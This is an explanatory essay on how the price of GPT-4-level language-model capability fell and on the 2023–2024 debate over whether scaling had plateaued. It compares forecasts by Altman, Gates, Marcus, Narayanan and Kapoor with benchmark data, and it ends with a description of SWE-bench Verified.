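Before 2023, the largest models had grown enormously, from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and a reported 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. On that trend, Erdil would have expected almost 10 trillion by late 2024. He gave four reasons for the reversal:

- Demand soared after ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the cost of running a model became more important relative to the cost of training it.
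- Research published in 2022 showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.
- Models that reason before answering generate many tokens that the user never sees, which makes fast, cheap generation more valuable.
- Companies could put extra compute into generating better training text instead of adding parameters.

He thought the first two had mostly run their course and expected models to grow again. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

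That forecast is hard to score because companies don't disclose their models' sizes, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI called GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, its largest model, so it probably had more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-5, released that August, cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output, a blended price of $3. This was less than GPT-4o's price, which by Erdil's reasoning suggests a fairly small model. Among open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, had 235 billion parameters, and its Qwen 3.5 Plus, from February 2026, had 397 billion. Both are far smaller than GPT-4's reported size, yet Epoch AI scores them 13 and 21 index points above it. Growth in size has therefore been less general than Erdil expected. He also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, which end in about 2028.

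### Getting the same ability from fewer parameters

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT sort the technical improvements that lower a provider's costs into those that reduce the number of active parameters and those that reduce spending on each one.

The simplest way to shrink a model is to train it on more text. With N parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6ND operations, and running the model takes about 2N per token, ignoring attention. If the model processes T tokens for customers during its lifetime, the total is

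$$C_{\text{total}} = 6ND + 2NT = 2N(3D + T)$$

Once customers have used three times as many tokens as the training text contained, running the model has taken as much arithmetic as training it. Suppose a developer could reach the same ability with half the parameters by tripling the training text. Training would take 50% more arithmetic, but each token customers used would take 50% less. The smaller model would take less arithmetic overall once customers had used more than three times as many tokens as the larger model's training text contained. Developers call training a smaller model on more text overtraining, because it uses more text than would give the best model for the same amount of training arithmetic.

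The amount of training text per parameter rose sharply. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study recommended about 20, and Llama 3.1-405B used 39. Qwen2.5-72B used 250 and matched Llama's index score with less than a fifth of the parameters.

Qwen2.5-72B also used about a fifth of Llama's training compute, so extra text cannot be the whole explanation. Better data and post-training probably contributed. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models gained almost 14 index points between Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.3 in December 2024 without growing in size. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained largely on text generated by other models, scored 131.0 in the same month, almost five points above GPT-4.

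Learning from a stronger model's output is called distillation. In its simplest form, a large "teacher" model writes the training text for a small "student". A developer with full access to the teacher can also use the probability it gives every possible next token. Training then minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{x} p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(x)$$

for each position in the text, where x runs over all possible tokens. Ordinary training uses only the one token that actually came next. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable, so the student gets more information from each sentence. Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, although neither company had confirmed it. Distillation requires someone to train the expensive teacher first, and the student's training cost leaves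 that expense out.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, reduce the number of parameters active for each token without reducing the total. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that these were often the cheapest open-weight models with high GPQA Diamond scores, while dense models remained cheapest at low scores. The mixture-of-experts models also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

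### Lower costs per parameter and thinner margins

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which reduces the data a chip has to fetch, but using too few bits makes the model's answers worse. Ng pointed out that companies hosting the same open-weight model could deliver different performance because they quantized it differently.

Better serving software keeps chips busier. With continuous batching, a server starts a new request as soon as an old one finishes, instead of waiting for the whole batch. Paged attention stores each conversation's keys and values in small blocks, which wastes less memory and lets a server handle more conversations at once. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the draft is good, the large model produces several tokens in about the time it would take to produce one, with no loss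 of quality.

Competition also pushed prices down. Companies that hosted Llama 3.1 had not paid to develop it, as Ng observed, so they could compete mainly on price and speed. Closed models also competed with one another. In August 2024, Techzine compared GPT-4o's new price with the $3.50 and $10.50 that Google charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's blended price was $4.90, so the cut moved GPT-4o from well above Google's price to below it. The timing is consistent with a response to competition, but OpenAI's costs may also have fallen.

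The original price may also have been unusually high. At GPT-4's launch, OpenAI expected a severe shortage of computing capacity, limited how much subscribers could use the model, and put developers on a waiting list. A company in that position has little reason to charge less, so part of the later fall in price could reflect the end of the shortage.

### How fast the price fell

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured one of these causes in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected results from language models of 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which better methods have the same effect as more parameters and more data. They estimated that the training compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year.

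This rate, a halving of the required compute every eight months, explains only a small part of GPT-4o mini's price. After sixteen months, training a model at GPT-4's level would have needed a quarter of the compute. If developers split compute evenly between parameters and text, that model would have half the parameters, but the price fell 150-fold. The study covers pretraining, so it leaves out most of the gains from post-training, serving software and thinner margins, as well as the savings from deliberate overtraining.

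Epoch AI measured prices directly, using six benchmarks. For each one, it chose a level of performance, such as GPT-4's score, then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that reached that level at a new lowest price. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year depending on the benchmark and level, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, so their rates are based on short periods.

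The price of GPT-4-level performance on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold per year. Readers can also calculate the rate at GPT-4's level on other tests from the fitted prices in Epoch AI's data. These prices are based on 75% input tokens instead of 80%, which puts GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model to match it | Date | Price | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
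| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 16-fold |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | $0.10 | 36-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi-4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 40-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 1186 points | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | October 2024 | $0.07 | 77-fold |

The price of GPT-4-level capability fell almost five times as fast per year when measured by Arena votes as when measured by MMLU, even though the starting model and price were the same. GPT-4-level capability was therefore much cheaper for some purposes than for others. Llama 3.1-8B matched GPT-4's HumanEval score for 10 cents, but it scores 115.4 on the index, almost 11 points below GPT-4. A developer who replaced GPT-4 with it based on the HumanEval score alone would probably have been disappointed.

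The 40-fold figure also has weaknesses. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-4's 33% is only about two and a half standard errors above that, so a cheap model did not have to be very good at science to match it. Epoch AI had no result for the original GPT-4, so it used the June snapshot's. The fitted line starts at $53 and ends at 8 cents, but the actual prices were $37.50 and 12 cents, which give a fall of about 27-fold per year.

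Epoch AI's data also seem to date some price cuts too early. They list the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 from its release, but the price Techzine reported that August comes to $5.25 on the same blend. These problems make the exact rate of decline unreliable, but they don't cast doubt on a very large fall in prices.

### Separating efficiency from competition

A price per token can mislead when one model needs far more tokens than another to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark, multiplying each model's token counts by its prices. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025. They kept models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted

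$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

where t is time and the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the cost falls for a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond it fell 5.3-fold per year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9).

To estimate how much of this came from efficiency, they looked at open-weight models alone. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their costs fell 4.6-fold per year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of computing performance falls by 30% per year. For GPQA Diamond, the total breaks down roughly as

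$$\underset{\text{total}}{5.3} \approx \underset{\text{competition}}{1.15} \times \underset{\text{hardware}}{1.43} \times \underset{\text{efficiency}}{3.2}$$

On the mathematics problems, more efficient methods contributed a similar factor of 3.3, but competition contributed 2.5. More efficient methods were therefore the largest cause on both tests, and competition accounted for most of the difference between the two totals.

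Their rates are lower than Epoch AI's partly because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and partly because their data begin in April 2024, after GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku had already cut prices. The efficiency estimate depends heavily on the assumption about open-weight models. If hosting companies also had high margins in early 2024 and lost them later, some of the apparent efficiency gain came from competition. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those that were poor value when released, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold per year, and the interval includes no decline.

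The best models did not become cheaper to use, even as the price of older levels of capability fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

### The price of GPT-4's level in 2026

In 2026, the cheapest models from the large companies are far better than GPT-4, so it is hard to observe a price for capability at exactly GPT-4's level. GPT-4o mini is still a useful reference. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o mini* lists it at $0.14 per million tokens, but the difference from $0.24 may reflect the firm's own blend of input and output prices rather than a price cut by OpenAI. OpenAI launched GPT-5 nano in August 2025 at $0.05 for input and $0.40 for output, a blended price of $0.12, and it scores 15 index points above GPT-4. It is a reasoning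 model, so it may use many more tokens per answer.

GPT-4-level text therefore costs an estimated 12 to 24 cents per million tokens, 150 to 300 times less than in March 2023. Most of that drop had happened by the end of 2024, when Phi-4 already cost about 12 cents. Since then, progress has meant better models at the same price more than lower prices.

Some people no longer need to pay by the token because they can run a model on their own computer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scores 136.8, more than ten points above GPT-4, and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, scores 145.0 and uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

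## Claims in 2023 and 2024 that language models had reached a plateau

Lower prices and longer context windows were not what many people had expected after GPT-4. They had expected a successor as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3. As the months passed without one, several prominent people argued that progress had stalled or soon would. They made four different claims:

- Larger models were bringing smaller improvements (diminishing returns).
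- Developers were running out of good text to train on.
- The Transformer design had a ceiling, so some abilities would not appear at any size.
- No company had released a model clearly better than GPT-4.

Anyone could check the claim about released models by trying them, but it could be true even if the other three were false.

### Altman, Gates and Lee in 2023

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) relayed a suggestion that cost was part of the reason, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million.

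Altman took OpenAI's continued progress for granted and was describing how it would happen, not predicting a plateau. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, he compared parameter counts to the clock speeds of computer chips, which manufacturers once competed to raise. Phones kept getting more powerful after clock speed stopped mattering much. He also thought that parameter counts might still grow and that future systems might combine several smaller models.

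In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt, "We have reached a plateau" (translation from BizPac Review, 2023). He expected GPT-5 to be little better than GPT-4, and his standard for a major improvement was the "incredible" jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (The Decoder, *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*). He admitted that he could be wrong and that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, disagreed. He also expected AI to become cheap and reliable enough within two to five years for use in drug development and health advice.

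Gates's forecast rested on his own judgment, and he had been wrong on this subject once before. He had doubted that OpenAI's approach would scale without explicit symbolic logic, until the company convinced him otherwise.

In December 2023, the journalist Timothy Lee argued in Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* that Google was the company most likely to leap ahead of OpenAI. Yet Lee noted that Google's own benchmarks put Gemini Ultra only slightly ahead of GPT-4. He concluded that either Google had made mistakes or the standard design was "starting to run out of steam". He suspected that scaling up conventional models was bringing diminishing returns, but stressed that this was only a guess.

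Outsiders could not tell from Gemini Ultra which explanation was right, because Google published neither the model's size nor its training compute. The company might have used far more compute than OpenAI for little gain, or about the same amount for about the same result. Lee's guess was more specific than Gates's. He thought further progress might require significant changes to help models handle long, complex inputs and reason about abstract concepts. Google announced a million-token context window two months later, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

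### The study behind Mollick's claim

By spring 2024, forecasts had diverged widely. On GPT-4's first anniversary, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote that the past year would be the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time (quoted in Willison 2024). Ethan Mollick opened his 9 April One Useful Thing post, *What just happened, what is happening next*, by claiming that language models' capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months.

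Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, replied within days in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, objecting that Mollick had misread his source. Marcus had warned in 2022 that the field might be hitting a wall, and Altman and Meta's Yann LeCun had publicly mocked the idea, as Marcus recalled in Fortune (2025).

That source was the study of training efficiency by Ho and colleagues. The 5 to 14 months that Mollick quoted are its 95% interval for how long the compute needed for a given performance takes to halve. "Performance" in the study means perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss L:

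$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

Marcus was right that the study measured efficiency, not capability. Halving the compute a model needs has the same effect as doubling the compute available, and a doubling buys very little. In the curve OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, L = aCᵇ + c, suppose that the exponent b is −0.05. Doubling the compute then cuts the part of the error that training can remove by

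$$1 - 2^{-0.05} \approx 3.4\%$$

Nothing in that calculation doubles except compute.

Marcus overstated his case when he wrote that the study had nothing to do with capabilities improving. More efficient training produces better models if developers keep using as much compute, and they were using far more. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2023 better methods helped as much as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. As a result, language models became far better at predicting text.

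The study could not settle the dispute, because the dispute was about the 13 months since GPT-4's release. Its data end in 2023, and Ho and colleagues warn that their method cannot give reliable estimates over short periods. Later work gives another reason not to apply the average to a single year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If efficiency advances in rare large steps, most years will fall well below the average.

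### Marcus's evidence from MMLU

Marcus also offered evidence of a plateau, since disproving Mollick's claim did not establish one. OpenAI had just published a chart comparing the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo's scores with those of other recent models. Marcus wanted a longer history, so he plotted the MMLU scores of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Scores rose steeply up to GPT-4 and then barely rose. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and, in OpenAI's tests, the new GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.7%.

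Marcus himself raised the objection that a model at 86% cannot gain another 40 points, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. He suggested that errors in the test might put the practical ceiling at 95%, but his "gut sense" was that models had not reached it.

Raw MMLU scores had to flatten. They rose by about 1.3 points per month in the 33 months between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and another 13 months at that pace would have brought the score to 103%.

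A fairer test uses the same logistic shape as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which each further point becomes harder to gain near the top. It converts a score p into

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, GPT-3 is at −0.25 and GPT-4 at 1.85. Thirteen more months at the same pace would give 2.67, or a score of about 94% (about 92% if the ceiling is 95% instead of 100%). That would have been a gain of five to seven points, but GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing. The ceiling therefore does not fully explain the flat line, which gives some support to Marcus's instinct.

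But GPT-4 Turbo was the wrong model for testing whether greater size brought diminishing returns. OpenAI charged about 60% less for it than for the original GPT-4, so it was probably not much larger. Marcus's long-held suspicion that it was a failed attempt at GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to be right. OpenAI seems to have been trying to offer GPT-4's capability at a lower price, so what a larger model could have done remained unknown.

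The choice of test also made a plateau more likely to appear. Only old benchmarks have scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-4 had already scored so high on many of them that later models had little room to improve. On MATH, however, the April version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 had in Google's testing. Marcus acknowledged some gains in OpenAI's chart but called them mostly modest.

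### Marcus's evidence from a word puzzle

Because of the problem with MMLU, Marcus looked for a test with more room for improvement and chose Connections, a daily New York Times puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four, each with a hidden link. Lech Mazur, who ran the puzzles on many models, supplied the data. GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but two versions of GPT-4 Turbo improved only modestly on GPT-4.

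This was better evidence, because no model was near the top. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a separate study of the same puzzle, the best model fully solved only 18% of games and did worse than novice human players. Mazur's later results, in *nyt-connections*, cover 436 puzzles:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat model | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Chat model | 27.9 |
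| Llama 3.1-405B | Chat model | 26.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Chat model | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat model | 21.0 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning model | 87.1 |
| o1 | Reasoning model | 90.7 |

Mazur gives models one attempt and partial credit, while human players may make several mistakes and are told when they are one word away. The models' scores therefore cannot be compared directly with Marcus's guess that bright people get 90% or more.

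Marcus's reading held up for ordinary chat models through the rest of 2024, as none that Mazur tested beat GPT-4 Turbo. But Connections is a narrow test, and a model could improve broadly without getting better at it. DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points below GPT-4 Turbo on Connections, although it is about seven points above both GPT-4 Turbo and the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Five months after Marcus's article, o1-preview scored three times as high as any chat model on Connections, so the chat models' flat scores were a poor basis for predicting how other kinds of language model would perform.

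Marcus's other evidence was that models still hallucinated and made "stupid errors", and that five to seven of them had reached GPT-4's level with none decisively ahead. Both observations were accurate in April 2024. But the same convergence would have occurred if other companies were catching up while OpenAI was still working on its next large model. That summer, in a guest article for VentureBeat, Cai GoGwilt, co-founder of the software company Ironclad, saw the convergence as a sign of a slowdown but not yet a plateau, and suggested that a shortage of training data might be one cause.

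### How much the absence of GPT-5 proved

In May 2024, after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Marcus argued in *GPT-4o hot take* that each day without a "GPT-5 level" model from any company was evidence of diminishing returns. That is true in principle, but the strength of the evidence depends on how soon such a model should have appeared if progress was continuing. Let p be the chance that it would have appeared by now without a plateau, and suppose that a plateau rules it out. The odds of a plateau then become

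$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1}{1-p}$$

The absence of a better model after 14 months was weak evidence of a plateau if such a model had only a 20% chance of appearing by then without one. Someone who started at 50% should have raised their probability of a plateau only to about 56%. If that chance had reached 70% by the end of the year and no better model had appeared, their probability should have risen to 77%.

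The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was the best guide to how long GPT-4's successor would take. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, made this point in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024), noting that GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3. An equally long wait after GPT-4 would have lasted until December 2025, so 14 months without a successor was weak evidence of a plateau, and even the 19 or 20 months that had passed by November 2024 were not unusual.

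In One Useful Thing's *Scaling*, published in September 2024, Mollick sorted models into generations by training compute. GPT-4 and its rivals had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The next generation would need 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and a billion dollars or more. No company had released a model of that size, which also explained the wait. Epoch AI later came to a similar conclusion, estimating that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used about twice GPT-4's compute and that xAI's Grok 3, in 2025, was the first model to use more than ten times GPT-4's compute.

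This was the strongest reply to claims of diminishing returns in 2023 and most of 2024, because nobody outside the companies had seen the experiment that would test them. The missing evidence also weakened confident forecasts of further progress, since nobody could point to a model showing that ten times GPT-4's compute would bring a large improvement.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on the limits of scaling

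In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that the trend towards larger models was no guarantee of what larger models would be able to do, and that companies might soon stop making their models larger. Their argument was broader than earlier ones and did not depend on the absence of a successor to GPT-4.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that scaling laws predict only perplexity. Users care about abilities, such as writing a working program, and no law predicts which new abilities a larger model will gain. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is a partial exception, since the company forecast the pass rate on part of a programming test as well as the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that abilities would become predictable if researchers found a measure that changed smoothly with model size, but they thought such measures were hard to find.

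They also suspected that language models might be able to learn only tasks that appear in their training text. If so, adding more text would stop helping once the new text contained no new tasks. They called the evidence incomplete and said only that they leaned towards this view.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that companies could get much more training data by transcribing YouTube, which holds about 150 billion minutes of video. If people talked throughout, at 150 words per minute and four tokens for every three words, the transcripts would yield 30 trillion tokens, twice what Llama 3 used. But most videos contain little or no usable speech, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected filtering to remove at least 90% of what was left. YouTube might then add a tenth of Llama 3's total or less. They did not predict when data would run out, because more is always available at a higher price.

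They thought text written by other models would fill specific gaps rather than replace human writing. The exception was self-play, in which a system improves by generating and checking its own attempts, as DeepMind's Go programs had done. They expected self-play to work in only a few areas outside games, possibly including code.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most original argument was that companies had more reason to make models cheaper than larger, because many useful applications were already possible with existing models but too expensive to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was more capable. They also cited chip clock speeds and airliner speeds, which both stopped rising after decades of growth, with no warning in the earlier trend. Altman had used clock speeds to argue that progress would continue by other means, which is compatible with their point.

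In "AI Scaling Myths" (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that language models might have "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left", or might already be done. This range weakens their case because it covers both a hundredfold increase in compute and no increase at all. They were more confident that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, but that claim is also hard to test because companies combine scale with new methods.

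### The reports of November 2024

The first reports about a larger model came from inside the companies. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes three articles that appeared within five days of one another:

- The Information reported on 9 November that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was better than its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some researchers at OpenAI thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks. One employee said it was stronger in language but might not be in coding.
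- Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. He said that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.
- Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations and that a new version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

These reports were better evidence of diminishing returns than anything Marcus had in April, because they concerned models the companies had built to be better than GPT-4. But most of the details came from anonymous employees, and the articles compared Orion with expectations, not with a published curve. In May, Altman had told staff that Orion would probably be significantly better than the last flagship model. Sevilla, who had talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Booth he thought their expectations had been extremely high.

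Whether Orion was a surprise depends on what "diminishing returns" means. Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that the term should mean results worse than the known scaling laws predict. A commenter on the economics blog Econlib made the same point in November 2024, noting that returns to compute had diminished from the start. With a scaling exponent of −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of the remaining avoidable error.

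*Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, an article from the venture-capital firm Foundation Capital, reports that Orion matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training. If so, the full run used five times as much compute as Orion needed to reach GPT-4's level. By a rough calculation with the same exponent, a fivefold increase cuts the avoidable error by about 8%, while the nearly 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have cut it by 19%. A complete run usually gains somewhat more, because developers make the training steps smaller towards the end. Even so, the scaling law would predict a jump well short of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

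The lack of reliable improvement in coding is harder to explain this way. Ege Erdil told Booth that high-quality data was especially scarce in reasoning and mathematics, and that each tenfold increase in scale required new innovations. A shortage of the right data could therefore limit some skills while the overall error continued to fall. The public could not test Orion until February 2025, when OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5.

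Lee saw the reports as support for his guess of the previous year. He predicted in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* that companies would continue to be disappointed as they scaled up Transformer-based models. Industry opinion also shifted quickly. In December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor noted in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that only a month earlier most of the industry had expected model scaling to continue for the foreseeable future.

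### The companies' replies

Altman replied to the November reports, "There is no wall." Booth reports that Altman posted this after Marcus claimed vindication on X. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had seen no signs of deviations from scaling laws.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of OpenAI's original paper on scaling laws, was more careful. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that scaling would probably continue, but that the only reason to think so was that it had continued before. He said critics had raised objections at every stage, and the worry about data was the latest.

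These answers were more compatible with the critics' claims than they sounded. In September, OpenAI had released o1-preview, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that letting a model think for longer could substitute for enormous increases in size. His example was a poker program that gained as much from 20 seconds of thought as from a 100,000-fold increase in scale. Poker is a poor guide to language, but o1-preview's Connections score shows that the approach worked on at least one task where chat models had stalled. Mollick described longer thinking as a second form of scaling. Progress could therefore continue even if Sutskever was right about pretraining. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* also took a middle position, arguing that scaling still worked technically but that users were seeing slower improvement and companies had promised too much.

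Most of these people had something at stake. Willison had warned in July that anyone who knew how good the next models were probably worked for a company whose valuation depended on the answer. Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars in November. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) reported that executives at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all denied a plateau, adding that "they would say that". Sutskever's start-up had less money and computing power than its rivals, so it stood to gain if scale mattered less. Marcus had staked his reputation on his prediction of a wall since 2022. Gates's forecast is unusual because it ran against his interests as an adviser to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder.

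### Which claims made checkable forecasts

Some of these statements can be compared with later events, but they vary greatly in precision:

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Altman | OpenAI will improve its models by means other than size | Partly: OpenAI does not publish model sizes |
| October 2023 | Gates | GPT-5 will not be much better than GPT-4 | Easy once GPT-5 exists |
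| March 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Progress will be faster than in the year after GPT-4 | Easy with a common scale of capability |
| March 2024 | Marcus | 2024 will bring seven to ten GPT-4-level models and no massive advance | Mixed: "massive" has no definition |
| April 2024 | Mollick | Models that clearly surpass GPT-4 are expected within months | Fairly easy |
| June 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Training compute will probably keep growing for now, despite pressure for smaller models | Fairly easy from compute estimates |
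| November 2024 | Lee | Companies will continue to be disappointed by scaling up Transformers | Hard: depends on private expectations |

Marcus's April article is missing from the table because it made no dated prediction. He wrote that the wall "may finally be approaching" and that a lot could change quickly. His March forecast was easier to test. In *Review of past predictions*, from January 2025, he judged all seven of its parts "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced but not released. He was right that OpenAI would not release a GPT-5 in 2024, although many people expected one. His claim that there had been no massive advance is much harder to defend, because o1 had come out that December.

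Marcus defined a "GPT-5 level" model as one that was, by community consensus, a huge leap in every area. He thought, with low confidence, that there might be no such model in 2025 either. Companies might instead produce models like o1, which would be very good at tasks with plenty of high-quality synthetic training data but only slightly better than GPT-4 at everything else.

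## May 2024 to February 2025: models that clearly passed GPT-4

While critics and companies argued about whether progress had plateaued, new models moved further ahead of the original GPT-4. The first to clearly surpass it is harder to identify, if that means leading by more than measurement error on several independent tests. By that standard, GPT-4o, from May 2024, falls short, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, is borderline. OpenAI's first reasoning models, from September, almost certainly qualify.

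### The chat models of 2024

The index scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the other scores come from the developers. Google's GPQA result is the one reproduced in Anthropic's October 2024 *Model Card Addendum*.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 36–39% | – |
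| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 53.6% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed by definition | 59.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (new version) | September 2024 | 132.7 | 128.5–133.8 | 59.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 | 65.0% | 49.0% |

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it described the model as "GPT-4 level" and stressed that this level would now reach far more people, including free users. GPT-4o was probably better than GPT-4 at hard science and mathematics, but the evidence for a clear overall lead is thin. Its GPQA Diamond score is about 15 points, or three standard errors, above the better of GPT-4's two known scores. However, OpenAI's own benchmark table lists the same version of GPT-4o at only 49.9%, which cuts the lead to two standard errors. On the index, GPT-4o leads by only 2.6 points.

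The evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed GPT-4 is stronger. It scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a gap of about four standard errors. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's index score at 130, so the only uncertainty in the comparison is in GPT-4's score, whose interval has an upper bound of 130.06. If the index's assumptions hold, there is therefore a little over a 5% chance that the original GPT-4 was at least as capable.

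Anthropic also claimed that Sonnet led GPT-4o, but its own scores were mixed. Sonnet's leads on GPQA Diamond and HumanEval were within sampling error, and it trailed on MATH. Goldman (2024), in *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up*, took the announcement as a sign of how hard it had become for any company to stay different from its rivals for more than a few weeks.

Google's September update deserved more attention than it got. In *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) reported gains of about 7% on MMLU-Pro and about 20% on MATH. They reported a similar gain on HiddenMath, a set of competition problems that Google keeps private, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the improvement. Willison, in *Updated production-ready Gemini models*, wrote that the new models "benchmark slightly better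 in various ways". On the index, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 5.5 points between its May and September versions, twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### Fixing real software

By mid-2024, several models scored around 90% on HumanEval, the programming test that companies had quoted since 2023, which left little room to show further improvement. SWE-bench Verified replaced it as the main coding test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes 500 tasks, each based on a reported problem that was later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem.

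A program then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the model solved the problem. The second passed both before and after, so it shows whether the model broke something else. The model gets credit only if its code passes both sets.

OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. It threw out 68% of them, mostly because the problem description was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. Fewer than a tenth of the remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

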